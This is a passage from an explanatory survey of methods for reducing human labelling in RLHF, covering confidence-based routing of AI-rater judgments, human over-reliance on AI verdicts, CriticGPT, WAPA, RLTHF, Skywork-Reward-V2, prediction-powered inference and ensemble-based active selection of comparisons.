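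The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the team had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team sampled it 50 times per sentence and threw out badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 votes on average. The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They worked without AI help and gave each sentence about 5.5 ratings.

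The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the people who rated a sentence 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which is still below the AI.) On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, though, the AI scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3%, and the formula shows where the gain came from:

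share routed = 280 / 1,918 = 14.6%

gain = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points

That is about 30 more correct labels. The 280 sentences took roughly 1,540 human ratings. At the raters' average speed of 25 an hour, that is about 61 hours, or two hours for each additional correct label.

The AI mislabeled about 111 of the 280 sentences it was unsure of, nearly half of its roughly 236 mistakes on the whole set. The other 125 or so were on sentences where it was confident, which no person checks under this scheme. Even if the human raters had labeled all 280 correctly, the combined accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

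The gain of 1.6 points is probably a slight overestimate. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the best combined accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences, and they had no separate set for tuning it. When a threshold is chosen this way, part of its measured gain is luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 still gave a gain when the team later collected new human ratings, which is reassuring. But the new ratings were for the same sentences with the same AI votes, so they don't show how well the threshold would work on new sentences. A developer would need one gold set to choose the threshold and another to measure the gain.

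The study also measured only label accuracy and did not train a policy on the labels. Lee and colleagues found that even a much less accurate AI rater can produce almost as good a policy. A 1.6-point gain in accuracy could easily make no difference to the trained policy, unless the corrected mistakes are of a kind that the reward model would otherwise have learned. The gain matters more when each judgment is used on its own, as in checking a finished model's claims.

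### When confidence is a poor guide

On preference data, an AI rater's confidence score may not track its agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between two chatbots' answers, with the small model Llama3-8B as the judge. Agreement with people rose steadily as the confidence threshold for accepting the judge's labels rose, when confidence was measured with the paper's own method. Agreement did not rise steadily with Simulated Annotators, an existing method that has a model imitate several annotators and measures how far they agree. A developer who raised the threshold on those scores would have paid for more human labels without getting more reliable AI labels.

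Asking the model how sure it is can work even worse. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, descriptions of 500 imaginary three-sided dice and asked it to predict how many of 100 rolls of each die would land on each side. Lail knew the true odds, so he could measure the model's error exactly. When the description contained no information, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the only information was that the die was weighted, confidence dropped to 0.4, though the predictions were about as wrong as before. When the description gave a close estimate of the odds, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence was only 15. Picking the cases where the model stated low confidence worked no better than picking cases at random.

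Low confidence also has two causes. The AI rater may be unable to predict what people would say, or it may correctly predict that they would disagree. Suppose one reply to a condolence message is formal, the other is chatty, and half of all readers prefer each. An AI rater that gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred is right, and a label from one more person records only that person's taste. The AI rater might also say 50% for a pair where 95% of readers would choose the same reply, and a human label would then correct an error. The vote share is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. This matters less for fact-checking than for preferences, because trained people mostly agree on facts.

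Lail separates the two causes by counting the AI's prediction as a certain number of human labels and adding the human labels already collected for that item. He tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He found that the model's prediction was equivalent to about five human labels, and items started with zero to ten human labels. A new label therefore makes up one sixth of the evidence on an item with no human labels and one sixteenth on an item with ten.

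With enough budget to label a tenth of the items, ranking them by how much a label would reduce the AI rater's uncertainty from lack of knowledge removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by ranking on total uncertainty. But choosing the items that had the fewest labels did nearly as well, removing 14.3 units. The uncertainty from lack of knowledge was about the same for every item, so ranking by how much a label would reduce it mostly followed the label counts too. A developer who starts with no human labels has no differences in label counts to use. The method would then help only if this uncertainty were much lower for some kinds of comparison than for others, which Lail's real data didn't let him test.

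### Helping the people who get the hard cases

In the DeepMind study, the human majority was still wrong on almost three in ten of the routed sentences. Jain and colleagues tried showing people some of the AI rater's work, though it might not have helped because the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences. They divided their pool of raters into ten groups, with about 72 people taking part in each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One of the nine saw a kind of debate, with two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

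Search results and quotations without any conclusions were the only kind of help that raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The figures below are for individual raters on the 280 routed sentences.

| What raters saw | All routed sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
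| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) |

Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people trusted it and made mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused it. Quotations alone improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the sources were still useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Debate caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either, and accuracy was slightly lower than for people working unaided. The debates were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, so people may have stopped reading.

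The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. If none of the assistance worked and the tests were independent, at least one p-value that low would still turn up almost one time in five. In a further test, the team offered raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for accuracy of 80% or more. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance, and among raters who could earn it, the benefit of quotations was no longer significant.

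The groups were too small for reliable majority votes, so the team repeated the quotations test with 264 people. Their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised the combined accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unaided people. Quotations may account for only part of this gain, because the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before, and many raters may have had practice. Among the groups that worked at the same time, quotations improved individual accuracy by 6 points. That equals about 0.9 points over the whole set (0.146 × 6), though majority voting may have increased the effect.

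In a later wave, practice raised the individual accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. The combined figure was 90.5% when raters were shown quotations, which is no real difference, and 88.9% when they were shown the AI's full output. On the routed sentences, the full output, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Every kind of help also made people slower. Keeping the same raters for longer may therefore help a developer as much as building them an assistant, and an assistant that helps beginners should be tested again once they have learned the job.

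OpenAI had already tried using AI to assist human raters, without routing comparisons between them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on errors in ChatGPT's code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into the code, so that the errors were known, and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

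In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough. For assisted reviews, contractors started with a draft containing CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unaided ones more than 60% of the time.

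People improved on CriticGPT mainly by removing false alarms. The DeepMind raters also had difficulty improving on the AI when they judged the whole set. The AI's help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. They raised overall accuracy only when the team restricted them to sentences where the AI was weak. OpenAI also reports that bugs CriticGPT invented sometimes led trainers to label code wrongly, a risk similar to that of the verdicts in the DeepMind study.

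A critic can also check labels that people have already given. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless and found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. A developer could use a critic this way to choose which human labels to recheck, which costs less than having another person redo all of them.

### Whose labels to buy

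Jain and colleagues argue that people will stay useful as raters because they are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. A reader of an earlier forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that treating people as right by definition is convenient for easy problems but fails on hard ones. Even on easy problems, each person is an authority only on their own preferences. An AI rater may predict one user's choices well and another's badly, and a developer who trains on its labels will then serve the second user worse.

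Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a problem of sharing a labelling budget among people. In their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), an AI rater reads a person's profile and predicts the probability that the person prefers one response to another. The developer can buy that person's true answer for some comparisons and keeps the AI's probability for the rest. Each person has a utility, which measures how accurately the resulting data represents them:

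utility U = 1 − average of (AI probability − true answer)², counting zero for every answer bought

The true answer is 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. If the AI gives the first response 70% and the person does prefer it, the squared error is 0.09. If the person prefers the other, it is 0.49. WAPA then spends the budget so as to maximise a sum over everyone:

welfare = sum of w · (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

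The weight w lets the developer favour a chosen group, such as students if the model is meant for teaching. ρ sets how much extra attention goes to people whom the data represents badly. At ρ = 1 the sum is an ordinary weighted average. Ding and colleagues' main alternative uses ρ = −5 and doubles the chosen group's weight. Other things being equal, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.77 then counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.87.

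Nobody knows the true answers before buying them, so WAPA estimates them with several larger models. Let p be the AI rater's probability for the first response and m the larger models' average. The score of a comparison is the squared error they lead one to expect:

score = m · (1 − p)² + (1 − m) · p²

| AI rater's probability | Larger models' average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
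| 90% | 30% | 0.57 |

Routing by the AI rater's confidence would send the second comparison to a person and keep the AI label on the other two. WAPA gives the third comparison top priority for human review, because the AI rater is confident and the larger models disagree with it. WAPA can therefore catch some of the confident mistakes that simple routing never shows to anyone, but not those that the larger models also make.

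The score also equals (p − m)² + m(1 − m). The first term is the disagreement between the AI rater and the larger models, and the second is the uncertainty that remains if the larger models are right. Lail would exclude this remaining uncertainty when it reflects a real split among people. Ding and colleagues count it because they want to know what this particular person would choose, which only that person's answer can show.

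For each possible purchase, the gain in welfare is approximately the product of three factors:

gain ≈ (score / number of the person's comparisons) × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The three factors are the expected correction, the priority of the person's group and how badly the data represents that person so far. WAPA buys the answer with the largest gain, raises that person's estimated utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. If ρ is below 1, further answers from a person become less valuable as their estimated utility rises, so WAPA starts buying from other people. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing one answer at a time gives the highest possible estimated welfare. The proof takes the models' predictions as given, so it doesn't guarantee the best result if those predictions are wrong.

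The researchers tested WAPA on four collections of role-play profiles, each with 67 to 77 invented people and more than 600 comparisons per person. The AI rater was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and three much larger models supplied the estimates. With a budget for 20% of the comparisons, WAPA raised average utility in the Africa collection from 81.9% to 90.2%. Choosing comparisons at random raised it to 85.5%, since replacing a fifth of the labels removes about a fifth of the error. For the favoured group, which the team had picked at random, WAPA raised utility from 81.0% to 94.4%.

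They then trained policies with DPO on the bought answers and the AI's probabilities together, and measured how well each policy predicted preferences on new comparisons. They also trained one policy on AI labels alone and another on true answers alone. The policy trained on WAPA's selection recovered 75–86% of the gap in average utility between these two, both for people in the training data and for new people. BAL-PM, an earlier selection method that combines disagreement among models with variety in the prompts, recovered 50–59%. Choosing the comparisons the AI rater was least certain about, with the same welfare weights, recovered 40–49%.

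The whole gap must have been only about one to two percentage points of utility, because WAPA's lead over BAL-PM, roughly a quarter of the gap, was 0.30 to 0.52 points. In two of the collections, the team also compared policies trained under four settings for the favoured group and for ρ. On people in the training data, no utility measure varied by more than 0.13 points across these settings. WAPA's lead over random selection was larger, at least 0.37 points. Choosing the right comparisons therefore affected the trained policy more than deciding whom to favour, even though that decision had changed the training data considerably.

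In a small blind test, 13 people ranked free-form responses by how well they suited a given profile. WAPA's average rank was about the same as that of the policy trained on all the true answers (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but WAPA came first less often, in 27% of cases compared with 38%. The raters were judging what would suit someone else, which isn't the same as asking the people the model is meant to serve.

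All the preferences behind the policy results came from synthetic profiles and were labelled by a language model, not by people. Ding and colleagues simulated buying labels by revealing ones already in the dataset. The larger models may well predict another model's choices better than they would predict people's, which would make WAPA look more efficient than it would be in practice. The team did use answers from 3,130 real survey respondents in the United States, but only to test label selection, not to train a policy.

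The 20% budget also excludes the cost of running the larger models, which used about 510 million tokens on the role-play data. That is around 2,000 tokens per comparison, close to what one of Lee and colleagues' AI labels took, so the cost is small compared with that of human labels. But a developer who has paid for the larger models' predictions could also train on them directly, so they are a fairer baseline for the value of buying human answers than the labels of a 4-billion-parameter model.

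## Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

When a developer sends a comparison to a person, the human label corrects only that comparison. If the AI rater makes the same mistake on a thousand similar comparisons, correcting them all takes a thousand human labels. Several recent methods train a reward model on the human labels to try to extend each correction to similar comparisons that nobody has checked.

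These methods mostly follow the same cycle. An AI rater labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs, and some of its scores contradict the labels it was trained on. People check a small share of these contradicted labels, the developer retrains the reward model with their corrections, and the cycle repeats.

A reward model's scores can contradict the labels it was trained on, because it learns general patterns better than it memorises single pairs. Suppose an AI rater picks the more accurate summary in 95 of 100 similar pairs and the less accurate one in the other five. The reward model learns to score accurate summaries higher, so in those five pairs it tends to score the rejected summary above the chosen one. This mismatch reveals the five wrong labels only because the AI rater labelled most of the similar pairs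 correctly.

### Ranking labels by the reward model's agreement

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) worked out this cycle in detail in *RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. They tested it on two public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of 161,000 human choices between assistant responses, and TL;DR contains 93,000 of the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

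After training the reward model, the team calculates a number for each pair:

score difference = r(response the AI rater chose) − r(response the AI rater rejected)

Sorting the pairs from the highest score difference to the lowest gives a curve that falls steeply, flattens out and then falls steeply again. The "elbow" is the bend after the first fall, and the "knee" is the bend before the second. The team also marks a "reflection point", where the score difference is the negative of its value at the elbow (−2 if the elbow is at +2).

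| Part of the curve | Reward model's view of the AI label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the elbow | Strong agreement | Keep the label |
| Elbow to knee | Weak agreement | Keep some of the labels for training |
| Knee to reflection point | Doubt or mild disagreement | People check, starting at the reflection point |
| Beyond the reflection point | Strong disagreement | Flip the label without asking anyone |

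With the elbow at +2, the reflection point is −2, so a pair with a score difference of −2.5 lies beyond it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an 8% chance that the AI rater's choice is the preferred one, so flipping the label is very likely right. For a pair at −1.5, that chance is 18%, and a person reviews the pair.

Xu and colleagues don't use human labels between the elbow and the knee, because they expect the AI rater to be right slightly more than half the time there. That reasoning is incomplete because an AI label can be flipped without human work, so a human label helps only as much as it improves on the better of keeping and flipping. At −1.5 it removes an 18% chance of error, but it removes nearly a 50% chance where the AI label is right about half the time. Avoiding the middle may still be sensible if those pairs are so close that people would disagree about them too.

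The next reward model trains on the human-checked pairs and the AI labels that look safe. The back-off ratio sets how far before the knee the safe part ends. It starts at 60%, which excludes many doubtful pairs, and falls to 10% as the labels improve. The team also repeats the human-checked pairs four times in the training data, because the AI labels would otherwise outweigh them.

The team ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. Labelling 6% of HH-RLHF therefore takes about six rounds and 9,700 human labels. At Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per label, that would cost about $6,500, compared with $108,000 for the full dataset. After the last round, the final reward model relabels every pair, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO.

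Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% for HH-RLHF with 6% of the human labels, and from 78.8% to 88.0% for TL;DR with 7%. Xu and colleagues concluded that their method matches full human labelling with 6–7% of the effort.

An experiment with the weaker GPT-4o mini as AI rater tested parts of the method separately. Accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed at about 75% after five rounds without human labels, and also after five rounds with human labels but without the back-off and the repetition. The full method raised it to 87.7%. So the human labels helped only once the team had removed some of the doubtful AI labels around them and given the human ones more weight.

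### What stood in for the human labels

The RLTHF experiments used no new human labels. When the method required a human label, the team took the one stored in the dataset. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They reasoned that both datasets contain many mistaken labels, which would otherwise collect among the doubtful pairs that the method selects.

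This weakens the 6–7% claim considerably. Each looked-up label carried information from the whole dataset, because whether it was reversed depended on a reward model trained on all the human labels. A developer who starts with no human labels can't get labels like that. Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority might produce labels nearly as good, but it would raise the labelling effort from 6% to 18%.

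The altered labels are also easier to predict, because they are constructed to match a reward model's scores. On unaltered labels for summaries, Lee and colleagues' reward model trained on human feedback reached only 79.3% accuracy, so accuracy near 90% would be hard to reach on such labels with any method.

The team also trained 3-billion-parameter policies on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the SFT model. The win rates include a run on the original human labels:

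| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All human labels, as stored | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF beat even the altered human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the back-off, which keeps noisy pairs out of the reward model's training data. In the table, reversing labels raised the HH-RLHF win rate by 4.7 points without any new judgments, which fits that explanation. One reward model also produced all the final RLTHF labels, and consistent labels may be easier to learn from than labels from many people who disagree. But RLTHF's lead is small, at 2.4 and 2.1 points, and each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way.

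The comparison with random human labels also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing which pairs to check, because the random version trained directly on a mixture of human and GPT-4o labels, while RLTHF had a reward model relabel everything first. On TL;DR there was little to gain anyway, since GPT-4o's labels already did as well as the stored human ones.

### From a small gold set to 26 million pairs

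Skywork AI, a Chinese company, applied a similar cycle to existing preference data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of them with prompts or responses written by language models. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting set barely improved the reward model, so they set out to find which of the existing labels to trust.

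The team used two grades of label, gold and silver. Fewer than 20 trained annotators made the gold labels, following a guideline that language models had drafted for each pair. The annotators could use search engines and other language models, and had to check facts with a search engine, but they made the final judgment. Groups of language models made the silver labels by voting. The team trained the reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones.

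The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each, the team trained a reward model and looked at how it did on the gold pairs. For every gold pair, they then fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose, the rule is:

pairs fetched = 8 if p is 0.5 or less; otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

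For a right answer, the rule multiplies 8 by one minus the confidence and rounds up to get the number of similar pairs to fetch. A confidence of 0.7 gives 2.4, so the rule fetches three pairs. It fetches one at 0.95 and four just above 0.5, so a wrong answer always brings in at least twice as many pairs as a right one. Language models then labelled the fetched pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the newly labelled pairs were added to the silver set.

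Unlike RLTHF, which starts from labels that look suspicious, this approach starts from mistakes that people have confirmed. It can therefore find mistakes in labels that the reward model scores with high confidence, provided the gold set contains a mistake of the same kind.

The second stage needed no more human work. The team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a public pair's label if this gold model gave the same label and so did either the first-stage reward model or the language models. That left 26 million pairs. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and preferred the reverse of 92% of the labels it rejected. When the team filtered with two older reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

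Liu and colleagues report collecting 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. At that rate, they would have collected roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, for a total of about $8,000 to $80,000. Elsewhere they say that people verified under 500,000 pairs. By either count, the number of pairs people checked was at most about 2% of the number in the final dataset.

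The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Reinforcement learning with the new model also produced better policies. On four instruction-following benchmarks, a Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 34.4 after reinforcement learning with the better of two older Skywork reward models, and 40.9 with the new one. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.2.

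### How much of the gain came from people

To test what the human labels added, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds with language models and the reward model filtering the data, but without gold examples to guide them. The average score rose from 71.0 to 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance. When they also reversed the rejected labels and trained on those, the score reached 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it.

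A test on the first round also supports this. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold pairs added 0.9 points.

The people in these tests had a lot of help, however. In a further experiment, the same annotators worked under three conditions, each with a different but comparable set of pairs:

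| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, with the drafted guideline and other notes | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 3.2 points |

Unaided people added little more than unaided language models did in the other test. Most of the benefit came from people who worked with AI tools and were responsible for the verdict. Differences between the sets of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may not be real, but the third is too large for those differences to explain.

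Agreement with the gold labels shows a similar pattern. Language models working alone matched them on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human-labelled examples, the models' agreement rose to 93% and 84%. People without AI tools reached 81% and 76%. The gold labels came from people using AI tools, so this comparison probably favours methods that work in a similar way.

The annotators also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The results are therefore better evidence about questions with a defensible answer than about matters of taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed guideline may miss minority preferences.

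Stronger AI raters have probably reduced how much human labels add since then, at least where answers are right or wrong. All of Skywork's language models voting together scored 87.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 83.4% for the team's best reward model. *Reliability without Validity* reported a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, which would correspond to about 94% accuracy if the right answers are split evenly between the two sides. The reward model was better at predicting real users' choices between chatbots, getting 79.8% right compared with 75.7% for the group of language models. Human labels may therefore stay useful for longer on preferences than on correctness.

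The model in training can also act as its own AI rater. In *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a model labels its own data and uses self-consistency, meaning how often its repeated attempts agree, to separate likely reliable labels from those that need an outside check. The checked labels also guide the model in writing new problems that it can solve. The paper reports average improvements on three reasoning benchmarks: 13.25% on GSM8K, 8.19% on MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems) and 13.16% on WebInstruct. Reasoning problems often have a verifiably correct answer, so these gains may not carry over to preferences, where the outside check is itself a matter of opinion.

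### Correcting an average

A developer can estimate how often people would prefer a new policy to the old one without knowing which of the AI's labels are wrong. The developer only needs to know how far off those labels are on average, which can be estimated from a random sample of human labels. Statisticians call this technique prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an AI judges 10,000 comparisons and prefers the new policy in 70% of them. People then label 500 of these, chosen at random. On the 500, the AI preferred the new policy 355 times (71%) and people 310 times (62%), so the AI overstates the win rate by 9 points:

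corrected win rate = AI's rate on all pairs + (human rate − AI's rate on the checked pairs)

corrected win rate = 70% + (62% − 71%) = 61%

The 500 human labels alone would also have given 62%, but adding the AI labels makes the estimate more precise. If the AI and the people disagreed on 75 of the 500 pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for the human labels alone. Reaching 3.2 points with only human labels would take about 800 of them.

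The benefit shrinks quickly as disagreement grows. Lee and colleagues' AI rater disagreed with people on 22% of summary pairs. At that rate, the margin in this example would be 3.9 points, and the AI verdicts would add almost nothing. Above about 24%, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the AI, though refined versions avoid this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight.

The checked pairs must also represent the rest. RLTHF sends people the doubtful pairs, where the AI rater is wrong more often than usual, so a plain average over them would exaggerate the rater's bias. A developer can correct for this by deciding in advance how likely each pair is to be checked, then giving more weight to checked pairs that were less likely to be chosen. If people check half of the doubtful pairs and one in fifty of those the rater is confident about, each checked pair counts twice in the first group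 and fifty times in the second.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to work out how to divide a budget between two kinds of feedback. Two AI models each predict a value for every item for free, such as how polite a message is on a scale from 1 to 25. Asking a person which prediction is closer to the truth costs one unit of money. Learning the true value, which also settles the comparison, costs a larger amount, ρ. The aim is to estimate some statistic as precisely as possible, such as how politeness varies with hedging words like "maybe".

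Comparisons provably can't fully replace true values when the true values contain information that the comparisons lack. In that case, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of items with true values shrinks to zero. For instance, if both AI models predict too high a score, the comparisons favor the lower prediction but don't show how far below it the true score is.

A second result gives a condition under which the best plan includes comparisons, for the case where the developer picks items at random:

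ρ > (information gained from a true value) / (information gained from a comparison)

Both gains count only information that the AI predictions don't already provide. If a true value adds 8 units of information and a comparison adds 2, the ratio is 4. The developer should then buy some comparisons if a true value costs ten times as much as a comparison, but the theorem doesn't determine whether to buy any if it costs three times as much. Dong and colleagues also show that, given enough data, their method does at least about as well as spending the whole budget on true values for randomly chosen items, even if the models it uses to guide the spending are poor.

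The proofs assume that people always pick the prediction closer to the truth. This assumption can fail badly, as it did when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported far fewer errors in assertive text. The test on 5,512 real online requests didn't check the assumption, because the team computed the comparisons from human politeness scores instead of asking people to compare predictions. In that test, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true values, and the intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

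The theorems are about estimating a statistic, so they don't give the best way to split a budget when training a policy. But they do suggest keeping part of any budget for slow, careful judgments, no matter how cheap the comparisons become.

### When the reward model learns the mistake

The cycle of training and checking works only if the AI rater's mistakes are exceptions. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a confident wrong answer and a cautious right one, and the AI rater chooses the confident answer in 850 of them. The reward model then learns to reward confidence. Many of the 850 wrong labels get high score differences, fall before the elbow and enter the next round as trusted data.

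The 150 correct labels now look like mistakes. RLTHF would flip, without human review, any that fall beyond the reflection point, making them wrong. People might check some of the others and confirm that they were right, but even repeated four times each, those confirmations would have to outweigh hundreds of wrong labels that nobody had questioned. CoAct's test has the same weakness, since a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

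As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels before the first round. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which for a quarter of HH-RLHF would be at most about 40 pairs. This check would reveal an AI rater that had misunderstood the task. But if a mistake affected 2% of the confident labels, a sample of 40 would contain none of the bad labels 45% of the time, and one or two bad labels would hardly lower the overall agreement.

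A larger random sample of confident labels costs little to check. If a mistake affects 2% of these labels, a sample of about 150 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one example, and labeling it costs around $100 at Lee and colleagues' price. A single example may be an isolated error, but the developer can then retrieve similar pairs, as Skywork's retrieval rule does, and see whether the AI rater gets those wrong too.

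Having people check a random sample of AI labels doesn't correct a mistake that those people also make. A gold reward model trained on their labels learns the same mistake, and prediction-powered inference gives an estimate that is precise but biased by it.

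## Choosing the comparisons that teach the most

Besides routing, which determines who labels each comparison, a developer can save labels through active selection, which means choosing which comparisons to label based on how much each label is likely to teach the reward model. If the model already predicts correctly, with 99% confidence, that people will prefer one response, a label confirming that prediction adds almost nothing.

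A prediction close to 50% has two possible causes, and a label helps with only one of them, so the developer shouldn't choose pairs on that basis alone.

### When a prediction of 50% is worth checking

A reward model's uncertainty about a comparison, like an AI rater's low confidence, arises either because people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model hasn't yet learned what they prefer (epistemic uncertainty). Extra labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

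A single reward model gives the same number in both cases. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points, can tell them apart. Where the labels settle a question, the members learn similar answers. Where they don't, the members' random differences remain and their predictions spread out. The usual measure of the spread is the variance:

variance = average of (member's prediction − average prediction)²

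Suppose an ensemble has two members. For one pair of responses, both predict a 0.5 chance that the first is preferred, so the variance is zero. For another pair, one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9. The average is again 0.5, but the variance is (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16.

Suppose a person now labels each pair and picks the first response both times. In the second pair, one member had given that answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If both members were equally credible before, the odds are now nine to one in favour of the member that predicted 0.9, and the weighted prediction for similar pairs rises from 50% to 82%. In the first pair, both members had given the answer the same probability, so the label doesn't favour either of them and wasn't worth collecting.

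Low variance shows only that the ensemble members agree, and they can all be wrong. If every member learned from labels that share an error, they will all repeat it, and active selection will skip the pairs that could have revealed it.

### Google DeepMind's online method

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings from this idea so far. The Google DeepMind team started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through SFT, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. Their baseline was offline RLHF, in which the starting model writes all the response pairs and raters label all of them before the team trains a reward model and a policy.

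Their own method is online, meaning that the reward model and the policy both change after every batch of 64 labels. One round works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 members predicts, for every pair, how likely a rater is to prefer the first response.
3. For each prompt, the rater sees only the pair with the greatest variance.
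4. The new labels update the main reward model and each member of the ensemble.
5. The policy trains on the labelled pairs and on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, including responses to 64 further prompts that no rater sees.

The ensemble takes little extra compute because its members share the main body of the reward model and differ only in small networks on top, which add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member combines a network that learns from the labels with a random one that never changes. The random part keeps the members from converging on one answer before there are labels to support it.

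In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about getting water from fruit and vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The variance rule selects the pair with the most variance, "positive" and "Neutral.", and the reward model can learn something about how to read the comment from a choice between them.

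Online training has a known weakness, which is that performance improves for a while and then collapses. Stopping early or training more slowly avoids the collapse but gives a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues found that they could prevent it by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that trains the policy:

signal = P(this response preferred to the other) − ½ + ε

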